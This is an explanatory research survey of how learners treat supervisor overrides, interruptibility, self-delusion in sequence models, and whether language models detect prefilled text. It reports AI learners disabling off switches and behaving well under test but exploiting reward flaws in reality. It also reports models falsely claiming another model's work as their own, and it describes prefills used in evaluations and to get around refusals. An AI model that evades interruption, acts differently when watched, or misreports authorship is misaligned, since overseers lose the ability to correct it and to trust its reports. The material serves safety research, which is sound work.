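Logging the executed action is also risky, because the learner then pools the supervisor's actions with its own. As with the travel agency's messages, this is harmless only if the environment is neutral. Suppose a supervisor sometimes takes over a delivery robot and asks pedestrians to step aside. They step aside 80 percent of the time for the supervisor, whose voice is plainly human, and 20 percent of the time for the robot. After 90 requests by the supervisor and 10 by the robot, the pooled success rate is 74 percent. If driving around people works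 half the time, the robot will choose to ask, and it will make about 80 more requests of its own before the pooled rate drops below 50 percent. An override sets the action from outside, like the do-operator in causal reasoning, but it also changes who is acting.

### What the algorithms learned

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms: Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa (one for each kind of policy value), and an evolution strategy. In their own environment, Simulation-Oversight, the learner chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but one time in ten it ends up in the one it didn't choose. Completing the task properly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the learner enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor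 aborts the real task and the learner receives −3.

They also used simplified versions of two grid worlds that Leike and colleagues designed in 2017. In one, a supervisor may stop the learner before it reaches its goal unless the learner first disables an off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the path gives a small reward but makes most later moves random. The table shows the policies after training and their expected rewards, calculated from the numbers above.

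| Learner | Behaviour in Simulation-Oversight | Expected reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, exploits in both | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, exploits in both | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation, exploits in both | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Chooses reality, exploits only there | 2.7 | Yes | No |
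| What the designers want | Chooses reality, completes in both | 1.8 | No | No |

In Simulation-Oversight, each algorithm's 100 training runs all ended in the same policy. Q-learning started with the intended behaviour because of how it broke ties, but its reward fell much lower as it trained. The evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more data, but it found a policy that behaves well in the test and badly in reality. Langlois and Everitt say the two lowest-scoring algorithms are arguably the best ones to have, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward is flawed.

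The results also correct an earlier explanation. Leike and colleagues had found that Sarsa takes modifications into account and Q-learning doesn't. They attributed this to Sarsa being on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, and Q-learning being off-policy, meaning that it can learn about a different one. But virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaves like Q-learning, and empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy are both on-policy but behave differently from each other. The difference comes from the objective, which for the two versions of Sarsa depends on whether the update uses the next action the learner would choose or the one that takes place. Orseau and Armstrong had already repaired Sarsa by switching the update from the action that takes place to the one the learner would choose.

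Policy-gradient methods, an important family of algorithms, don't fit the scheme. One of them, REINFORCE, directly raises the probability of actions that did well. Langlois and Everitt tried it on a choice among three levers in which the environment favours whichever levers the policy makes unlikely. It averaged −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa, and 0.55 for the evolution strategy. They left a precise account of its behaviour to future work, and Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether policy-gradient methods can be made safely interruptible. This gap is significant because developers commonly train language models with these methods.

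### The cost of ignoring overrides

No algorithm behaved correctly in both grid worlds. The learners that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they treat both a supervisor's override and self-inflicted damage as modifications of their actions. A robot that ignores overrides for this reason will also fail to protect its own motors.

Designers can avoid this problem by choosing which action to log. If they log the executed action when the supervisor overrides the learner, but the chosen action when the whisky alters the learner's behavior, Q-learning will ignore the supervisor and avoid the whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that logging the chosen action works only if the modification depends on the learner's choice in the current state and not on its whole policy. Someone also has to decide in advance which modifications the learner should take into account.

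Whether a learner should ignore overrides also depends on what happens after training. If the supervisor leaves, as a safety driver in a test car eventually might, the learner should not rely on being rescued. If the supervisor stays, a learner that ignores overrides makes wrong forecasts. In the two-state example it predicts 2 and gets 1.67, and the warehouse robot would keep going out in the rain and being carried back. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that someone switches off every night at two o'clock. It shouldn't resist, but it should first put down what it is carrying. They suspect that this needs a completely different solution.

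Langlois and Everitt also use causal diagrams to distinguish an incentive to steer the environment towards states with fewer overrides from an incentive to shape the policy itself. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) casts some doubt on this kind of analysis. It shows that one diagram can support opposite conclusions if the rule behind one part of it changes in response to another part, as it would if a supervisor adjusted when to step in as the policy changed. The propositions about the four objectives follow from the equations and don't depend on the diagrams.

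### Robots that learn from takeovers

Many researchers now train robots with a person standing by who takes control when something goes wrong. A common starting point is HIL-SERL, the method of *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which reached a 100 percent success rate on nearly all its tasks within 1 to 2.5 hours of training. It saves all steps in one store and copies the human-controlled ones into a second store of demonstrations. Training draws equally from the two, so if the person controls 10 percent of the steps, about 55 percent of the training examples come from a human. The parts the robots handle, such as a RAM stick or a timing belt, respond the same way whoever commands the arm, so pooling the human's steps with the robot's is reasonable.

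Methods differ in what they save when a person takes over. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a large pretrained model that proposes a movement and a small network that learns to adjust it. An earlier method, RLT, overwrites the stored proposal with the person's correction, so the small network trains partly on human proposals but receives only the model's proposals once deployed. *BEE* stores both the model's proposal and the person's correction. Its robots succeeded 91.2 percent of the time on average, against 57.5 percent for RLT, and needed human control on 30.5 percent of steps instead of 49.0. The two methods differ in other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to storing both.

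Assigning credit is also a problem within a single attempt. Suppose a robot misaligns a plug, and a person takes over ten steps later and finishes the job after another twenty. If the robot learns from recorded outcomes with $\gamma = 0.97$, the misalignment gets a value of $0.97^{30} \approx 0.40$, even if the robot could never have recovered alone. Like the empirical policy value, this estimate includes help that may be missing later. HIL-SERL instead computes each value from its estimate for the robot's own next action. If the values were stored in a table, the person's success would not raise the value of the mistake until the robot could do the same. But when a neural network raises its estimate for the person's action, it also raises its estimates for similar actions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic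 Manipulation* that such mistakes still end up with inflated values. Their method lowers the values of the faulty steps before a takeover whenever the robot's estimates favour its own action over the person's. Across five tasks, it had a success rate of 82.5 percent, compared with 58.0 percent for HIL-SERL.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar correction in *ReF-HIL*. They label each step 1 if a human was in control and 0 if the robot was. These labels are the same as the query record, and they use them to lower the values of up to ten robot actions before each takeover. Their robots reached 90 percent success after 18 to 63 minutes of training.

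Other methods make takeovers part of the reward. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF that gives a negative reward when a takeover begins, and *Res-HIL* (2026) also uses the timing of takeovers to shape the reward. This reverses Orseau and Armstrong's proposal, because it gives the learner a reason to avoid being overridden. That is probably harmless for a robot arm that inserts plugs, since inserting them well is about the only way it can prevent a takeover. It would be a much worse idea for a system that could influence its supervisor in other ways.

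Rewarding takeovers is also risky, because the robot can learn to get into trouble to earn the reward. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) gives a bonus for human-controlled steps, so that the robot explores in the directions people show it. An ordinary learner would also credit that bonus to the actions just before the takeover. *Q-OIL* therefore trains two sets of estimates, the first using only the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current step but uses the first set's estimates of future reward, so the bonus is never credited to the earlier mistakes.

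Teegavarapu and colleagues watched eight people supervise a simulated robot over 24 training runs. People tended to take over when progress had stalled for a while, not when a single action looked bad. Langlois and Everitt model interruptions with $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which can't represent this unless the state includes recent history, and they altered the off-switch world so that interruptions wouldn't depend on the past. What triggers a takeover affects which learning methods look good. Six algorithms ranked in the same order with simulated supervisors who react to stalled progress as with real people. The ranking matched less well when the simulated supervisors reacted to single bad actions.

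In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected 400 web sessions in which users and language-model agents interleaved over 4,200 actions. Some users only watched, while others took over completely. The researchers used the record of who acted to train models that predict when a user will step in, and users rated agents with these models 36.8 percent more useful. An agent can use such predictions to decide when to pause and ask. A reward maximiser would need the same information to adapt to overrides, so the agent's objective matters.

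The person's actions may not be worth copying. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, train a robot model on actions labelled as better or worse than expected, and label every human correction as better. They concede that taking over is disruptive and that even experts' interventions vary in quality. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were worse than their ordinary demonstrations.

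*ROVE* (2026) traces part of the problem to the handover. When operators take control of a humanoid robot, they often hesitate or pull its hands back while they adjust to its posture. The method therefore separates this adaptation phase from the recovery that follows. Over three rounds of training, it raised success at erasing a whiteboard from 45 to 80 percent, whereas imitating the takeovers directly made the starting policy worse. These operators violate the human half of causal neutrality, because they move differently after taking over from the robot than they would if they had brought it to the same position themselves.

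## A sequence model that mistakes its own actions for an expert's

In the travel agency, the problem arises because a client's response depends on who acted. A learner can also fail when nobody responds in this way, because it loses track of which actions were its own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes this failure in sequence models, which are programs that predict the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. A language model is a sequence model that predicts pieces of text. If developers train a sequence model on records of an expert at work, it learns to predict the expert's next action, and they can make it imitate the expert by carrying out whatever it predicts. But the record then contains the model's own actions in place of the expert's, and the model draws the same conclusions from them as it would from the expert's. Ortega and colleagues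 call the resulting errors self-delusions.

### Seeing an action and taking it

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the underlying distinction with a farmer's sprinkler, whose use depends on the season. Suppose it runs mostly in dry months. Someone who sees it running can infer that there has probably been little rain, but a person who switches it on learns nothing about the rain by doing so.

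Conditioning on an action, written $P(x \mid a)$, means treating it as an observation, which is evidence about whatever caused it. Intervening, written $P(x \mid \text{do}(a))$, means setting the action from outside, which cuts the link to its usual causes. The "do" is called the do-operator.

### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. Let $\Theta$ be the number of the box with the prize, where each box is equally likely. Let $A$ be the box that someone opens, and let $O$ be $+1$ for the prize and $-1$ for the frog. The expert knows $\Theta$ and always opens the box with the prize, so $P(A=a \mid \Theta=\theta)$ is 1 if $a=\theta$ and 0 otherwise. The model learns from records of many of the expert's games, which contain $A$ and $O$ but not $\Theta$. Every record therefore shows a prize.

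The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could without knowing $\Theta$. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has opened box 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\Theta=1 \mid A=1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1.$$

The model then predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right.

Now the model plays in the expert's place. Its prediction for the first move is still 50–50, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it conditions on this choice, the calculation is the same as before, and it again predicts a prize with probability 1. It would predict the same after picking box 2, even though a box picked at random holds the prize only half the time.

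The mistake lies in the factor $P(A=1 \mid \Theta)$, which describes how the expert chooses. The model in effect flipped a coin, which picks box 1 with probability 1/2 wherever the prize is. Putting that in gives

$$P(\Theta=1 \mid \text{do}(A=1)) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac12,$$

$$P(O=+1 \mid \text{do}(A=1)) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12.$$

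A neural network needn't calculate any of this to go wrong. It has only ever seen prizes follow choices, so it predicts a prize.

### Equal effects and unequal evidence

After the box is open, the two ways of updating give

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a),$$
$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

Both formulas contain $P(o \mid \theta, a)$, the effect of opening box $a$ when the prize is in box $\theta$. This effect is the same whoever opens the box, so $Y(a, \text{human}) = Y(a, \text{AI})$ in every game and the environment is causally neutral. The formulas differ only in $P(a \mid \theta)$, the evidence that the choice of box gives about the prize. So an action can have the same effects whoever takes it, but give different evidence depending on who took it.

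Erasing the query record is therefore risky. Suppose a log contains 90 games played by the expert, who won them all, and 10 played by the model, which won 5. The boxes treat both players alike, and the expert won more often by choosing the box to suit each game. If someone deletes the query record because the boxes treat everyone alike, the log shows a 95 percent success rate but no longer shows that the model's own rate is 50 percent.

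Pooling a supervisor's actions with a robot's therefore requires both a neutral environment and a supervisor who sees nothing relevant that the robot can't. If a supervisor notices a bent pin outside the camera's view and moves the arm to compensate, the robot may learn that the movement works in general.

The travel agency's program does use the query record, but Cohen and colleagues' theory doesn't cover an expert with private information, because it assumes that the employee decides from the recorded history alone. Ortega and colleagues suggest a parallel in the brain, which sends a copy of each motor command to the sensory system. According to one hypothesis, this is why people can't tickle themselves.

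### Why the correct rule is Thompson sampling

When the game has many rounds, the imitator should treat all its past actions as interventions and all outcomes as ordinary evidence. If $\Theta$ stays fixed and the expert's choice depends only on it, the probability of the next action is

$$P(a_{t+1} \mid \text{do}(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t}) = \sum_\theta P(a_{t+1} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t}).$$

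The easiest way to sample from this sum is to draw one value of $\theta$ from the current beliefs and then act as the expert would if that value were true. This is Thompson sampling, a method for learning by trial and error. When an imitator doesn't know where the prize is, it guesses, acts on the guess and learns from the result. If it finds the frog in box 1 and the prize doesn't move, it opens box 2 next time.

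Ortega and colleagues also tried a noisier game with five levers. The best lever pays out 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. The expert pulls the best lever 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent.

Suppose the model starts with no idea which lever is best, pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. That result is three times as likely from a bad lever as from the best one, so the probability that lever 3 is the best should fall from 20 percent to about 8. But if the model mistakes its own pull for the expert's, the choice counts six to one in favour of lever 3. Despite the failure, the combined evidence then favours lever 3 by two to one, and its probability rises to 33 percent. After ten such failures in a row, the odds in favour of lever 3 over any other lever would be 1,024 to 1.

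In one published run, a model that conditioned on its own actions pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although lever 1 was the best, and won only 5 times. In three runs where the model treated its actions as interventions, it tried several levers and pulled lever 1 in at least four of the last five rounds.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) varied how reliable the expert and the feedback were. They found a sharp boundary between settings where conditioning on past actions did no lasting harm and settings where the learner repeated its first choice indefinitely and was still right only one time in five after 2,000 rounds. The arithmetic above suggests why. If the best lever paid out 95 percent of the time and the others 5 percent, a failure would count 19 to 1 against the lever just pulled, outweighing the 6 to 1 in its favour.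 The problem is also less common when the expert makes more errors, because the expert's choices are then weaker evidence.

### When the problem disappears

If the model can see everything the expert used, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. For example, a note on the lid with the prize's location would give the model all the information it could get from the expert's choice. The information doesn't have to be that explicit. Ortega and colleagues expect that in many domains the observations are rich enough to identify the task, making any delusion negligible.

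*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes the intermediate cases. The delusion is small if most of the evidence about the hidden factor comes from how the world responds, and large if most of it comes from the expert's choices. The paper's example is a self-driving car trained on people who had heard the weather forecast and slowed down for ice. The car hasn't heard the forecast, so it may conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice. It would get evidence of the ice only when it started to skid.

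Giving a learner a longer history to make up for missing information can backfire, because the history includes the learner's own actions. Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated running robot to imitate an expert that knew the target speed, while the robot could see only whether it was running above or below that speed. Letting the robot also see the last five steps made it do worse when it was trained only on recordings of the expert, but not when it was trained with the expert's corrections to its own runs.

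### Training with factual and counterfactual signals

Ortega and colleagues propose a form of training that teaches a model to treat its own actions as interventions:

1. Before each observation, the model predicts it. The training penalises the model by $-\log P(o)$, where $o$ is what actually happens. This is the factual signal.
2. Before each action, the model predicts what the expert would do. It draws its own action from this prediction and carries it out, so that this action enters the history.
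3. The expert, who knows $\Theta$, then reveals what they would have done. The penalty is $-\log P(\bar a)$, where $\bar a$ is the expert's action. This is the counterfactual signal, because nobody carries out $\bar a$.

In the box game, after the model has opened box 1, the expert names box 1 in half the games and box 2 in the other half, so the model learns that its own choice is not evidence of where the prize is. The procedure resembles DAgger, an older algorithm in which an expert labels situations that the learner has reached. DAgger was meant to help with unfamiliar situations. That problem shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but self-delusion remains even if the prediction is perfect.

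In a conversation, the same word can come from the user or the model, so Ortega and colleagues treat $x$ (written by the user) and $\text{do}(x)$ (written by the model) as different symbols. A sequence of three binary symbols therefore has $4^3 = 64$ possible histories instead of $2^3 = 8$. The model must learn how to respond to each, and its input must show who wrote each symbol.

The counterfactual signal also requires an expert who is available throughout training, because recordings are not enough, however many there are. If the recorded expert opened box 2 and the model opens box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with box 1 may come from a game with the prize somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem.

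Vuorio and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the learner explore without the expert. Since the learner's actions don't depend on the hidden factor, a second network can learn to infer the factor only from the effects of those actions. They apply this network to the expert's recordings and train the imitator to act on the inferred factor. In three simulated control tasks, the method clearly beat plain imitation, matching DAgger in two and coming close in the third. They also prove that recordings alone can suffice, but only if there are infinitely many and each visits every combination of state and action infinitely often.

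*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also works from fixed recordings. It separates factors that only the expert can see from noise that neither the expert nor the learner can see. The learner infers the factors from the history and also uses the history as an "instrument" to filter out the noise. An instrument must be unrelated to that noise, so the method can't work if the same disturbance affects both the history and the later actions.

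A model can also learn from the results of its own actions without any expert. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, trained a small model on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had a fixed code, and the code for the other five varied at random. The experts always knew the full code, so the model learned to expect success after flipping the last switches. The researchers measured this delusion as the KL divergence between the model's predictions of success and the true probabilities. Further training on the model's own attempts, with failures marked as failures, reduced it from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's accuracy at finding the code rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, because it still didn't know the code for the five random switches.

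### Tests on language models

Douglas and colleagues suggest how a language model could delude itself. When asked who wrote a paper, it might guess "Maxwell". The text it continues from now names Maxwell as the author, and in its training data such statements usually came from people who knew the answer. The model may therefore go on as if its guess were fact.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, ran a test similar to the lever game. They gave Gemma2 models a history of random choices among ten options, with the last choice repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model (2 billion parameters) picked the most frequent option 96 percent of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14 percent of the time. Self-delusion would produce the small model's behaviour, but so would a simple tendency to copy.

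In Sinha, Arun and colleagues' *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a model had to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. The researchers replaced its earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They scored each addition separately, so an old error didn't automatically make the next answer wrong. More errors in the history still led to more new errors, even in models with over 200 billion parameters. This is a slightly different delusion, because the model had all the information it needed to add correctly, but the history was misleading about how careful the writer was. Sinha and colleagues say the model drifts towards a personality that makes errors.

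*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of wrong answers suggested by a user with those of wrong answers placed in the model's own earlier turns. The user's suggestion deserves more weight than the model's earlier guess, because the user might know something the model doesn't. But in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy on spatial reasoning problems fell by an average of 39 percent with the user's errors and 37 percent with the model's supposed errors. On controversial questions, the models switched sides in 18 percent of responses when the user took the opposite view, and in 28 percent when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the user's suggestion appeared once and the model's supposed answer could appear several times.

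### Does reinforcement learning remove the effect?

Reinforcement learning should help, because the model trains on the consequences of its own actions. Schmied and colleagues found that when the history contained at most ten repetitions, this training reduced how often the model chose the most frequent option from 70 to 35 percent. With many repetitions, the rate stayed high.

The most encouraging result comes from Sinha and colleagues, who found that Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering kept their accuracy stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the training rewarded success instead of likely continuations. But the models also received the history without their earlier reasoning and worked out each answer afresh, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

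Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers did little for most of the small models Nam and colleagues trained. When they added wrong earlier answers to the training conversations, accuracy after such answers was 43 percent higher than with ordinary training. This resembles the counterfactual signal, since the history contains a bad action and the reward depends on the right one. But the gains did not reliably carry over when models had to correct their own mistakes.

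Reasoning models can also be misled by text in their own reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that large models could identify irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly, but struggled to recover when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers added one sentence to an agent's reasoning about a grid, claiming that a second look had shown another move to be correct. The agent switched to preferring the suggested move in every case where it had given its original choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 percent of cases where that probability was at least 0.95.

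Training models to ignore their own earlier text altogether would be a mistake. The rule for interventions assumes that an action rested on nothing beyond the visible history. If a model reasons at length and the developers then delete the reasoning, the remaining answer is evidence of what the reasoning found. Likewise, an agent that had really checked the grid a second time would be right to rely on the result. To reject the inserted sentence, an agent would have to check the grid again or notice that someone else had written the sentence.

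## Language models that notice text inserted in their name

Some language models can tell, at least sometimes, that someone else wrote a passage in their own turn. This could protect an agent from a sentence planted in its reasoning, but it complicates safety evaluations, many of which rely on prefills.

A chat model receives the whole conversation as one long text, with markers separating the user's parts from its own, so whoever controls that text can insert a prefill, which is text written in the model's name. Testers use prefills because the behaviour they worry about is rare. A developer who wants to know whether a model would stop halfway through stealing data could wait a very long time for a theft to begin, so they write the first half themselves and see how the model continues. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists other uses, such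 as replaying one model's transcripts to test another and getting around a model's refusals. Some schemes for controlling untrusted models also edit or replace the models' outputs. The results are easiest to interpret if the model treats the inserted text as its own.

A language model computes the probabilities of the next word from the text it receives, so it would continue exactly the same text in the same way whoever wrote it. But the model might never have written the text that a tester inserts in its name, which is called a prefill. The prefill may differ from the model's own writing in style, opinions or hidden formatting, and it may lack the reasoning that would have led up to it. A prefill is therefore usually a slightly different action from the one the model would have taken, and the difference can reveal that the model didn't write it.

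### Detecting a prefill and resisting it

Wang and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, define prefill awareness as a model's ability to distinguish text it produced in the current conversation from text that someone inserted or edited. Harmful text is a poor test of this ability, because a model that rejects an inserted sentence about taking over the world may have recognised that it didn't write the sentence, or may just be objecting to the content.

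The researchers therefore used harmless questions such as "Tea or coffee?" GPT-5 wrote 3,000 of them. About half remained after duplicates were removed, and GPT-5 reworded each of these seven times. A question counted for a model only if the model chose the same option all seven times. Without this filter, a changed answer might only mean that the model had no settled preference. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 652 questions consistently, and eight models answered enough of them consistently to take part.

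The researchers then inserted text in one of three places:

- In the reasoning, they wrote a few sentences that leaned towards one option and broke off mid-sentence. Some companies don't let outsiders prefill a model's real reasoning, so for those models the text went into a visible block labelled as thinking.
- At the start of the answer, they wrote about 25 words in favour of one option, again breaking off mid-sentence.
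- In an earlier turn, they wrote a complete answer, after which the user asked for a final choice.

The researchers measured two outcomes, detection and resistance. A model detects an insertion if it answers "not me" when asked afterwards whether all its earlier text was its own. It resists if its final answer moves away from the option the inserted text favoured, whether or not it mentions an insertion. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 prefers wildflower gardens to manicured lawns. After a turn praising lawns was inserted in its name, it resisted by choosing wildflowers. But it did not detect the insertion, and explained that its first answer had "leaned toward what's conventionally valued", as if it had given that answer itself.

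The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 did each when the inserted text argued against its usual choice.

| Place of insertion | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

The model never answered "not me" about text it had written. Wang and colleagues summarise such results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of insertions a model catches and the share of genuine text it accepts. Catching 35 percent of insertions with no false alarms gives 67.5 percent, while guessing gives 50. Across all models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08).

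The detection rates are lower bounds, because the model had to answer immediately. When asked in the most effective way, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 95 percent of insertions in its reasoning. A warning about prefills at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But the warning also made the model doubt genuine text. In the earlier-turn condition, the model moved away from its own unaltered answers 12 percent of the time, up from 1 percent.

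### What gives a prefill away

In this main experiment, the model under test had written the inserted text in a separate conversation, where the researchers told it which side to take. It was therefore reacting to a mismatch with what it would have written in the test conversation, not to another model's style.

To separate the effects of style and opinion, Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the inserted passages while keeping the arguments. For Claude Opus 4.5, rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, enough to raise a 20 percent detection rate to 54 percent, but had little effect on resistance. Inserting passages that argued against the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 32 and the odds of detection by only 1.7. But rephrasing made no difference to detection by Gemini 3 Flash, which responded more to the opinion.

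When the writer could imitate the style of five genuine answers, Claude Opus 4.5's detection rates for inserted text fell from 34, 35 and 9 percent to 6, 0 and 0 percent.

When Claude Opus 4.5 explained its verdicts, it cited different clues in each condition. For insertions in its reasoning, 97 percent of the explanations mentioned an odd structure, mainly the visible thinking block. The model rarely produces one for casual questions, so some of that detection may result from how the researchers had to run the test. For inserted openings, 77 percent mentioned the style and 57 percent mentioned claims to experiences the model lacks, such as tasting food. For earlier turns, half mentioned a contradiction between the inserted answer and the final one. The model had created that contradiction by changing its answer, so resisting an insertion can give the model evidence of it. The model wrote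 these explanations after its verdicts, and they may not describe what caused them.

A model with a low detection rate may still be sensitive to style. Gemma 3 27B, which detected almost nothing in the main experiment, flagged 1 percent of passages in capital letters, 33 percent of those in pirate dialect and 96 percent of those in a babyish internet slang.

Safety evaluations involve more serious content than questions about hot drinks, so the researchers repeated the test with 331 items on power-seeking, deception and everyday morality. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 87 percent of insertions in its reasoning, compared with 49 percent for the harmless questions, but its balanced accuracy at detecting them fell from 67 to 53 percent. It resisted mainly because it objected to the content, not because it recognised the insertion. It generally treated the objectionable text as a leading question or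 as its own mistake. After an inserted turn condemned waking a niece for school, the model reversed the verdict and said it had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

### Transcripts of agents at work

Evaluations of AI agents use much longer prefills. Wang and colleagues took 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent steals model weights, sabotages research or opens data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and another model sent them back for revision until they looked realistic. The researchers cut each transcript just before a late act of misconduct and had the tested model write the next message. GPT-5.2 avoided further misconduct 94 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Claude Opus 4.5 admitted in 48 percent of cases that something had gone wrong, but most models did so in less than 10 percent.

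When the researchers then asked who had written the earlier messages, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88 percent of the transcripts. Those answers were all correct, but they are hard to interpret because a model that disowned all misconduct, including its own, would give the same ones. To rule this out, the researchers would need transcripts in which Claude Opus 4.5 really had misbehaved, and these are very hard to obtain.

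Harmless transcripts are easy to obtain, so the researchers could include controls. Six models fixed software bugs, carried out simulated office tasks and chatted with simulated users, and then each judged its own transcripts and those of the others. Accuracy varied widely with the model, the task and the question. With the standard question, Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80 percent on the software transcripts and 52 percent on the chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41 percent on software and 74 percent on chats. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 54 to 86 percent on software when the question listed signs of a prefill. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason first lowered its software score from 80 to 52 percent. If models had a stable sense of what they had written, their accuracy shouldn't depend this much on how they are asked.

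Some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had passed its tests, it claimed the fix and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the work it was shown, including most of its own successes.

Hidden metadata also revealed the source of the text. Inspect, the testing software that the researchers used, stored an identifier with each message from GPT-5.2. When Inspect reloaded a saved transcript and sent it to certain other models, it added the identifier to the end of the message as a coded string between two tags. Inspect's viewer did not show the tags, but the model received them. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 34 percent of the chat transcripts with the tags and 10 percent without them. In one case, it explained that it "would not insert hidden tracking data"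 into its responses. On the software transcripts, removing the tags raised the rate from 43 to 51 percent, though with only 47 transcripts in each group this could be chance.

In a further experiment, 14 models judged the same 198 published conversations, in each of which the researchers had replaced one of the assistant's turns. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an 80 percent chance of rating a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one. GPT-4o-mini had a 36 percent chance, which is worse than guessing. The surrounding turns came from public datasets, not from the tested models, so the experiment measures how well a model spots a change of author, which is not quite the same as recognising its own text.

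When the researchers asked only for a continuation, every model mentioned tampering less than 1 percent of the time. In one test, they inserted an irrelevant passage about a programming tool into a conversation about a Holocaust denier. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100 percent when asked directly, but ignored the passage when it continued the conversation. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post on this research by Africa, Souly and colleagues from March 2026, likewise described the ability to notice tampering as shallow, inconsistent and rarely spontaneous.

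### Lower entropy on a model's own text

A model may also respond to an insertion in ways that neither its answers nor its comments reveal. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a response in the entropy of the model's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one). Entropy is 0 if the model is certain what comes next and 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely. The unit is the nat.

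Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then processed all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the effect can't be explained by one model writing more predictable text than the rest. Llama-3.1-70B did not show the effect before post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. G. and Lindsey report that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text.

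The effect grows with model size and during post-training. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters, while at around 70 billion the gap between a model's own answers and those of others was 0.1 to 0.4 nats. Checkpoints of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, showed no effect at first. After training on example answers, the effect appeared only when the text was in the assistant's turn. After training on preferences between answers, it also appeared when the same text was in the user's turn or had no chat formatting, and reinforcement learning widened the gap further. The first two kinds of training are off-policy, so a model evidently doesn't need to be trained on its own output to respond to it differently.

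Part of the explanation is surprise, defined as $S = -\log p$ for a token to which the model gave probability $p$. When a model picks its own tokens, its average surprise equals its entropy. Average surprise is often higher for text from elsewhere. For example, if a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, its entropy is 0.33 nats. If another writer uses each word half the time, the model's average surprise is 1.20 nats, almost four times as high.

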